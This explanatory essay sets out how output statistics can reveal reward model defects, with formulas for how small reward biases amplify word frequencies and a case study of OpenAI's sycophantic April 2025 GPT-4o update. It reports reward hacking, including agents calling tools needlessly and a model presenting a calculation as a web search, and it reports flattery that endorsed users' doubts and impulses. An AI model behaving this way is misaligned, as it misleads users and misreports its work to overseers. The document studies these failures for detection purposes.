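# Population-level output statistics as early warnings of reward model defects

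## Reward models, their defects and the statistics of what a model writes

A reward model is a program that rates a language model's answers during training. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT use the ratings to adjust the language model so that it produces highly rated kinds of answer more often. If answers also get higher ratings for something the developer never meant to encourage, such as a particular word, greater length or agreement with the user, that becomes more frequent too. A program can count most such things across many answers, so a developer could in principle notice a fault in the reward model by watching the counts. Whether this works depends on where the ratings come from and what the developer counts.

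### From pretraining to a chat assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer a question helpfully. Further training turns it into an assistant, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of good example answers written by people or by existing models. The next is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The model receives only a score at this stage, not a better answer to imitate, and whatever raised the score becomes more common.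 Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

A commercial model trains against several signals at once. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each signal carries a weight. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, give a simple case from the training of research agents, which are models that search for information over many steps:

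$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

Here one signal checks whether the output has the right form, the other checks whether the final answer is correct, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets their relative weights. With λ at 0.2, a well-formed wrong answer still earns 0.2. A flaw in a signal with a small weight may have little effect. Adding a new signal can also reduce the influence of the older ones, which OpenAI believes happened in the update described in its 2025 account.

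A reward signal can be a fixed rule, such as a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or a trained model. The term "reward model", in its broad sense, covers both.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard recipe for training a reward model comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers. For each prompt in one part of the data, a labeler ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Records of which answer a person preferred are called preference data.

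The reward model is a language model with its output changed to a single number for each prompt and answer. Training ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Most reward models use it, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). Equal scores mean even odds. If answer A leads by one point, the formula predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training penalizes the reward model for giving a low probability to the answer the labeler chose.

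This procedure doesn't record why a labeler chose one response over another, so any feature that helps predict the choice, such as accuracy or a tidy list, can raise the score. The data are also noisy. The training labelers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so more than a quarter of the judgments might have gone the other way with a different person. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a plain-language companion to the paper, OpenAI names the labelers, the researchers who wrote their guidance, and the customers who supplied the prompts as influences on what the model learned.

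Once trained, the reward model can rate any number of answers in place of the labelers. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. They added a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, because a policy optimized too strongly for an imperfect score exploits the imperfections.

### Three kinds of reward defect

A reward defect is a systematic gap between what the reward scores highly and what the developer wants. Random misjudgments tend to cancel over many updates, but a consistent bias pushes the policy in the same direction each time. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy exploits such a gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, sorts cases into four levels, from surface features of the text up to the environment in which the model acts. For repairing a reward, it is more useful to sort them by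 where the fault lies.

A reward model has a spurious preference when it scores answers higher for a word or format that doesn't make them better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward meant to encourage a playful personality tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Most cases involve more ordinary features. *Debiasing Reward Models* deals with length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and bold text. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones in RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences. Most of the features the search found were structural, such as length thresholds and counts of list items, which a tally of words and phrases would miss.

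Better reward models still have this problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*, including the leader on RewardBench2 at the time. When they put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. They also found length biases in both directions. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the data to remove that bias, penalised wordiness and could rank a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. A developer therefore cannot assume that a length defect will make answers longer.

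A reward can also have the wrong target. It may measure its quantity accurately, but that quantity only stands in for what the developer cares about. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT‑4o included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Clicks show approval, and people sometimes approve of agreement when disagreement would serve them better. OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Ordinary preference data also favour agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. More careful labelling would not fix this, because the data correctly record what people liked.

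A faulty check rewards the appearance of work whether or not the work was useful. The clearest examples involve tool calls, in which a model sends a request to an outside program such as a search engine. Ma and colleagues found research agents that called search tools and then ignored the results in their reasoning, because training had mostly rewarded the act of calling. In a chemistry task in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), the reward gave credit for each required call and no penalty for extra ones. The policy made 18.33 calls per question where 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of its attempts it used up its allowance without answering. The opposite happened during the development of *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images, when the tool score gave full marks to answers with no tool calls and the policy stopped using tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that even a reward based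 only on the final answer does not penalize needless calls as long as the answer is right.

These kinds of defect overlap. Labelers may favour long answers because length looks like effort or because long answers often do contain more, and the choices used to train the reward model don't record which reason applied. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several spurious features at once, and that correcting one can shift training pressure onto another. If so, a count that returns to normal after a repair is weak evidence that the reward is now sound.

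### Output statistics and what to compare them with

An output statistic is a number computed over many answers, often the prevalence of a feature, meaning the share of answers in which it occurs. Output statistics exist at three levels.

Lexical statistics count words and phrases. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) lists ordinary English words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve", "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous". Word counts can also reflect something other than a preference for certain words. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), newer models swear more than older ones, mainly when they are stuck on a task. A rise in swearing might then come from harder tasks rather than from a reward for swearing.

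Stylistic statistics describe an answer's length, formatting and sentence structure. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that frontier models overuse nouns turned into verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses with a dropped "that" (as in "the book she read"), compared with a baseline of paraphrases. The effects were smaller in a set of essays and differed notably between models. In *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, Dolan (2026) describes a preprint on epanorthosis, the figure of speech in which a writer denies a plain description and replaces it with a grander one. The preprint found early signs that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others, which an average over all genres could hide.

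Topical statistics record what answers are about, such as the share that give medical advice. Word counts measure this poorly, so developers usually have another model read each answer and assign a category. The nearest published figures concern forbidden content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of that model's answers would comply with the company's harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 answers. Any mistakes the grading model makes carry over into a figure like this. Tool calls per answer don't belong to any of the three levels, but developers can count and compare them in the same way.

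A statistic is hard to interpret on its own. An average answer length of 3,311 characters is long or short only relative to a baseline, and two comparisons provide one.

One comparison is between model versions. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT‑5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters, up from 2,676 for GPT‑5.2. Answers grew by 24% while the main score barely moved, from 63.3% to 62.6%. Both models faced the same conversations, so a change in what users asked cannot explain the difference. The extra length is not necessarily a defect, since a developer may want longer answers.

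The other comparison is between product conditions, the settings in which people use the same model. A condition can be a chosen personality, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation), a tool, or an app such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The creature words clustered among users who had selected one personality, which pointed OpenAI towards the training for that personality. Broadly, this comparison shows where a change occurs, whereas comparing versions shows when it began.

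### Why one answer is not enough

Some faults are rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a search. The research paper behind that account, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a rate in GPT‑5.4 of 35.2 per 100,000 turns of conversation, or about one in 2,800. Someone who reads a hundred answers has a 3.5% chance of seeing a case, and may well mistake it for an ordinary search. A million answers would contain about 350 cases.

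Other faults lie in how often something appears across many answers, so they can't be seen in a single answer. OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. Suppose a word occurs in 200 of a million answers from the old model and in 400 of a million from the new one. There may be nothing wrong with any of the 400, and no reviewer could say which 200 are extra. But if the answers are independent, chance would typically move a count of 200 by about 14, so the increase is clear in the total.

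### What would count as an early warning

The question is whether a developer who tracks such statistics across versions and conditions can detect a defective reward before users notice, and identify which reward it is.

A warning is early only if it comes before users complain. OpenAI's first count of creature words found a real increase, but the company made the count after users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so it was a diagnosis. An early warning could still come after release, but the safest time is before release, when the developer can give the new model the openings of recorded conversations and examine what it writes next.

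The warning also has to help developers find the cause. A word may become more common because of new training data, a revised system prompt or different users, even when nothing is wrong with the rewards. If a reward caused the increase, a developer who knows only that the count went up can forbid the word in the system prompt, but the same reward will continue to shape the next model.

The choice of statistic matters as much as the timing. Before releasing the 2025 update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users and looked at aggregate measures, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results looked good. A reward based on approval had made the model more agreeable, so a test that also measured approval showed an improvement.

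## How a slight reward bias becomes a large change in frequency

A preference too slight for any single labeler to notice can make a word several times more common in the trained model. Training the reward model turns the preference rate into a gap between scores, and reinforcement learning then turns that gap into a change in frequency. Most of the amplification happens during reinforcement learning, because frequency changes exponentially with the score gap.

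### From a preference to a reward gap

Solved for the scores, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the lead that reproduces a known preference rate p:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose people choose the answer with a certain word 52.5% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equally good. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will score answers with the word 0.1 higher than otherwise equally good answers without it. This difference is the word's reward uplift, and it can be measured in the same way for any other feature of an answer.

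Collecting more labels does not remove this kind of bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider labelers whose judgments shift under stress. If a fifth of the labels come from stressed labelers, and each of those labels is 15 percentage points more likely to favour one kind of answer, the overall preference moves from 50% to 53% and the reward gap becomes about 0.12. A larger dataset would only give a more precise estimate of the 53%. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a shift among preference labelers, but the arithmetic is the same for any consistent bias.

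### From a reward gap to a frequency

Reinforcement learning usually weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a given prompt, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and r(y) is the reward for answer y. The first term is the policy's average reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and its unit is the nat. The weight β is the amount subtracted from the average reward for each nat of divergence.

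The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by Z, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective makes the terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

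$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. The result is much older than language models. Physicists know the exponential form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

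Now take two answers that are equally good except that one contains a word with a reward uplift of δ. In the ratio of their new probabilities, Z and the shared part of the reward cancel, and only a factor of exp(δ/β) remains. If answers with the word are otherwise scored like answers without it, the same factor applies to the odds that an answer contains the word. With q₀ as the word's prevalence before training and q₁ as its prevalence at the optimum,

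$$\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With an uplift of 0.1 and a β of 0.05, the exponent is 2 and the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A preference of 52.5% to 47.5% therefore raises a word's frequency from 1 in 10,000 answers to about 7 in 10,000.

The result depends heavily on the penalty weight β. The table keeps the uplift at 0.1 and uses four values of β from the experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

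| β | Odds multiply by | A word that began in 1 of 10,000 answers | A feature that began in half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 7.4 of 10,000 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 of 10,000 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 of 10,000 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 of 10,000 | 52% |

These weights are meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and giving a reward signal a fifth of the total weight cuts its uplift to a fifth. A developer therefore can't predict how far a word will spread from a preference rate alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that with no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer. A tiny uplift could then determine which of two otherwise tied answers gets all the probability.

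Repeated training compounds the effect. Some developers reset the penalty partway through training, so that it measures distance from the partly trained model instead of the original one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with the penalty weight divided by k. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, one round multiplies the word's odds by 2.7 and three rounds multiply them by 20. By the same reasoning, a defective reward reused across several model versions could do more damage in each one, if every version starts from the previous one.

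### Why the training metrics hardly move

Developers watch the average reward and the KL divergence during a run. A sevenfold rise in a rare word barely changes either. If the word is the only thing that changes, the divergence is

$$q_1 \ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + (1-q_1)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

With q₀ at 0.0001 and q₁ at 0.00074, the KL divergence is about 0.0008 nats. The average reward rises by about 0.00006, because only about 6 more answers in 10,000 receive the 0.1 bonus. Ordinary variation between batches of prompts would hide both changes.

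The same uplift and β take a common feature from 50% of answers to 88%, with a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, almost 400 times that for the rare feature. So a defect that favours lists or long answers might show up in the usual training curves, while one that favours "goblin" would go unnoticed there but would show up in a count of the word.

### Juzek and Ward's word counts

The derivation shows that a slight preference could be enough to cause a large change in frequency. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, of Florida State University, looked for evidence that this happens with the words people associate with AI writing.

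Juzek and Ward's first attempt, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), was inconclusive. They searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found 21 words that spiked between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused. "Delves", for example, went from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. The words were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and other collections than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which counts against the idea that the model simply copied its training data. In a rating study, 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without such words. The 607 usable ratings of those pairs showed no significant preference overall. Abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence did worse than the abstracts they were paired with, perhaps because some participants already took the word as a sign of AI writing.

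The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, the pretrained model (Base) and the finished assistant (Instruct). Preference training for Llama 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO's inventors derived it from the same exponential formula, so the amplification argument also applies here.

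Juzek and Ward took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and cut each in half. Both models continued the first half, and GPT-4o removed repetitive loops and stray comments from the results. This left 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. The five largest significant increases, with "underscore" added from sixth place, were these:

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Times as frequent |
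|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| nuance (verb) | 0.6 | 39.0 | 64 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 32 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |

The ratios at the top of the list are unreliable. In a collection of this size, a rate of 0.6 per million means only one or two occurrences, so a single extra "nuanced" in Base's output could have cut the ratio by a third or more. Some words are also on the list by accident, such as "radar", which rose 27-fold because several of the sampled abstracts were about radar and Instruct's output stayed on topic better. The overall pattern is much more reliable than any single ratio. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more frequent than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

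### The rating experiment

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer texts that contain these words. They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords and discarded any version that was too long or short or that used one of the 21 notorious words from 2024. They scored the rest by adding up how much each word's frequency had increased between Base and Instruct. The experiment used 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract.

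One study recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South, where AI companies often hire labelers; 90% were in Africa. Excluding those who failed attention checks, read implausibly fast or finished too few items left 4,039 ratings. Given two versions, participants chose the one with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

In the formula, a preference of 52.4% gives a reward gap of 0.096. That gap would multiply the odds of the preferred kind of text by 6.8 at a β of 0.05, and by 2.6 at a β of 0.1. A preference that looks negligible in a table of ratings could therefore, in principle, produce a severalfold change.

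The evidence for the 52.4% preference is weaker than it appears. The main significance test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences among participants and abstracts, but its reported significance test compares the preference with zero, when it should compare it with 50%. The figures from this second analysis imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true preference could plausibly lie anywhere from 49.3% to 55.5%. Small errors in the measured preference produce very large errors in the forecast. At a β of 0.05, the low end of that range would cut the odds by about 40%, and the high end would multiply them by about 80.

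The paired texts also differed in many words at once. If ten words contributed equally to the gap of 0.096, each would have an uplift of about 0.01, which would raise its odds by only a fifth at a β of 0.05. At the same β, the 29-fold rise of "underscore" would need an uplift of 0.17, equivalent to a 54% preference for that word alone. The experiment may therefore explain the direction of the increases in the table, but it can't explain their size.

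In pairs where the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Taken at face value, 46.6% implies that the word's odds should fall to about a fifteenth of their original value, yet "nuanced" had the largest increase of all. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the fact, and they suspect that people had come to recognise the word. Meta's own labelers, whose choices are not public, may have had different preferences.

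Comparing Base with Instruct does not isolate the effect of preference training, because Instruct also went through instruction tuning, safety training and work on tool use. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other steps is known to cause overuse of particular words, but more recent work on models with published intermediate stages makes that argument harder to defend.

### Where the formula fails

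The formula describes a policy that has finished training and can represent any distribution of answers. For a rare word, the pull towards that end point is very weak. In the worked example, a policy that kept the word's frequency at 1 in 10,000 would score only about 0.00002 reward points below the best attainable value of the objective. The policy also has to write the word before the reward can reinforce it. One answer to each of the 31,000 prompts in the InstructGPT work would produce such a word about three times in total. The actual rise may therefore be well below sevenfold unless the policy also learns from similar words.

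A weak penalty can let training end up far from the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward that marks answers as valid or invalid and a model that can't represent the ideal distribution. With a small β, training then tends to collapse onto a few valid answers. Collapse can also result from how developers estimate the penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, one common method led to partial or complete collapse at all four weights in the table above.

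Features also come in bundles. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact result for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. The odds change by

$$\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over answers with the feature}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over answers without it}}$$

where both averages are over the starting model's answers. This reduces to exp(δ/β) only if the feature adds a fixed amount and nothing else differs. Suppose a rare word earns nothing itself but appears only in lists, that half of all answers are lists, and that the reward gives every list an extra 0.1. At a β of 0.05 the word becomes about 1.8 times as common. A developer who traced the rise to the word and removed any reward for it would change nothing.

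Exceptional answers can outweigh typical ones in these averages. Suppose 99 of 100 answers with some feature score 0.1 below answers without it, and the hundredth scores 0.4 above them. The feature lowers the reward on average, but at a β of 0.05 the exact formula multiplies its odds by 30. So when the penalty is weak, a prediction based on the average uplift can get the direction of the change in frequency wrong.

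The difference in average reward between two kinds of answer seems to predict fairly often which kind will become more frequent. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user favours a wrong answer and compared the average scores that public reward models gave to answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had an instruction-tuned model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less on the others. These results support the predicted direction of the change, but the experiment did not test its predicted size.

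The factor of 7.4 applies to odds, so prevalence rises about sevenfold only for rare features. A feature already in 90% of answers can reach at most 98.5% under the same conditions. A negative uplift divides the odds, so the formula also covers features that become less frequent. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the Instruct version used none. The paper attributes the loss to Meta's preference training, but comparing the two versions can't separate the effect of that stage from the effects of the others.

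Sometimes the reward doesn't cause the shift. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked published copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, from successive stages of training to pick a word. The pretrained model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common choice, at 14%. Preference training then reduced it to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would have seen a small rise and might have wrongly attributed it to the reward.

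Other features rise at both stages. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tracked the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in five families of open models. It became more frequent after fine-tuning in all five, and again after DPO in both families that had published that stage. In the preference data for those two, the chosen answers contained the construction 14.7% and 26.5% more often than the rejected ones. If the construction is rare in both sets, those figures correspond to preferences of about 53% and 56%, roughly the bias the derivation needs. Peng and colleagues call the evidence observational and propose retraining the models on edited preference pairs to establish the cause.

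A feature can also shift when the preference data hardly mention it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) examines brands that most chatbots recommend over better-known rivals. In three open training pipelines, DPO raised these brands' share of the models' picks by 11 to 24 percentage points. But a search of one pipeline's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice on the relevant kinds of product found the recommended brand in only three chosen answers and one rejected answer. Parikh suspects that the models learned a broader taste from the other AI models that judged the pairs. Whatever the cause, the increase came from comparisons about something else, so a developer who searched the data for brand names would have found almost nothing to correct.

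## Two reward defects that reached ChatGPT users

OpenAI has published accounts of two reward defects that reached ChatGPT users. In April 2025 an update made GPT‑4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had many statistics before that release, and they looked good. Between November 2025 and April 2026, successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI counted those words months before it found the cause.

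### GPT‑4o in April 2025

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT‑4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the A/B tests that followed, in which different groups of users got different versions. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, which employees called HH, and those who got it were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

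The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gave a vaguer account, saying that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The difference matters because an analyst can count extravagant compliments but not a sense that the model is slightly off.

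OpenAI sided with the users in the A/B test. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, and complaints began right away. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version had the same problem to some degree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a late-March update called GG, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A comparison of HH with GG would have understated the defect because GG was already flattering. OpenAI had people searching real conversations at the time,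 but they were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

### How several harmless changes could add up

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model more sycophantic, partly because the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

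Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 below an equally good plain one, while signals based on approval score it 0.3 above. If approval signals carry a share w of the total weight, the net reward for flattery is

$$-0.2\,(1-w) + 0.3\,w = 0.5\,w - 0.2$$

Now suppose two separate changes each give approval a quarter of the weight. Either change alone leaves flattery with a net reward of −0.075, but the two together raise it to +0.05. Someone who tested each change separately would conclude that the reward still discouraged flattery.

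Counting flattering answers would be a more sensitive test. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the amplification formula implies that each change multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 3.5, and the two together multiply them by about 12. The count would rise after only one change, while the net reward was still negative.

The wording of ChatGPT's system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could have encouraged flattery. OpenAI's account focuses on training, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as having a more limited effect than training. But the company's first remedy that Sunday was a new system prompt, which it expected to remove much of the harm.

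### Why the aggregates misled

The A/B test and the new reward both measured what users liked. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of plain answers and 85% of flattering ones, and an update raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 60%. The overall thumbs-up rate rises from 81% to 83%, even if flattery leaves people worse informed. Running the test on more users would only make the company more certain of the improvement. Return visits aren't an independent measurement, since people may also return because the model flatters them.

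Later experiments support this explanation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. After receiving validating advice about a conflict, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the validating assistants higher on preference and trust, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the assistant with the worse effect.

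Good scores on offline evaluations did not rule out sycophancy either. Wu and colleagues also describe a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks and affirmed false beliefs more often, but they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discourages the behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so OpenAI could have identified the statistic it needed well before the release.

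OpenAI's remedies partly reflect this. Just after the rollback, the company said in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised sycophancy tests before deployment, a trial phase for volunteers, better A/B tests and more weight for hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over personality or honesty problems even when the A/B results look good.

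Giving testers more say means relying more on their impressions, and *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, questions whether people's impressions of a model's personality are stable, or informative about how risky an update is. A count could help colleagues check an impression. If a tester says that a model tries too hard to prolong conversations, someone can measure how often its answers end with an offer or a question, and compare that rate with the old version's.

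The pressure behind the misleading metric continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after some users complained that the safer GPT‑5 was cold, an internal memo included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Would counts of praise or agreement have shown it?

Nobody has published such counts for HH and GG, so we can only infer the answer, which is probably yes for praise. The Model Behavior team complained about visible features of the text, and users noticed similar ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people recognise ChatGPT's flattery by words and phrases such as superlatives and stock endings like "Would you like me to...".

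The usual objection is that a phrase count ignores whether the praise was deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, try to measure the undeserved part. They score the praise in a response, P, and estimate how much the situation warranted, W, from the quality of what the user wrote and the ability one would expect of that user. Excess praise is

$$X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

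Congratulating a five-year-old on a correct sum scores little or no excess, but saying the same words to an engineer scores a lot. Given one response that people marked as excessive and one they did not, the score ranks the excessive one higher about 92% of the time. GPT‑5.4 did so 70% of the time when simply asked to judge.

A plain count of praise may still be good enough for comparing two versions of a model. If both versions answer the same messages, each message has the same W for both. More praise then means more excess praise, except in answers where the praise still falls short of what the user deserved. The count doesn't show how much praise would be right, but a developer doesn't need to know that to tell whether an update changed something.

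The choice of messages matters more. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15.1% of GPT‑5.4's responses overall, but in 53.9% of its responses on moral reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. A test set dominated by maths and science would have left almost no signal. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had not appreciated how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where this kind of flattery is likely to be common.

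Agreement is harder to count. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats it as separate from praise. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, a model can go along with the error without praising the user, or praise the user and then correct the sum. Much of what worried OpenAI about the April model, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, can happen without praise. The Washington Post tried a simple count on 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT has problems saying no*, it found about 17,500 answers that opened with words like "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as many as opened with "no" or "wrong". But users are often right, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the same figure for an earlier version of the model or a check on which users were wrong.

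OpenAI later measured sycophancy in real traffic. In early A/B tests of GPT‑5's main chat model, a random sample of responses showed that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paid users than with the most recent GPT‑4o. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. A/B tests, which had misled OpenAI in April, could therefore measure sycophancy once someone had chosen a suitable statistic.

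These figures come from a comparison with a later GPT‑4o, so they don't show how much HH differed from GG. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT‑5. If the grader behind that score fails to detect some kinds of sycophancy, training may have made GPT‑5 more prone to them, and a check with a similar grader would miss them too, just as the thumbs-up rate missed flattery.

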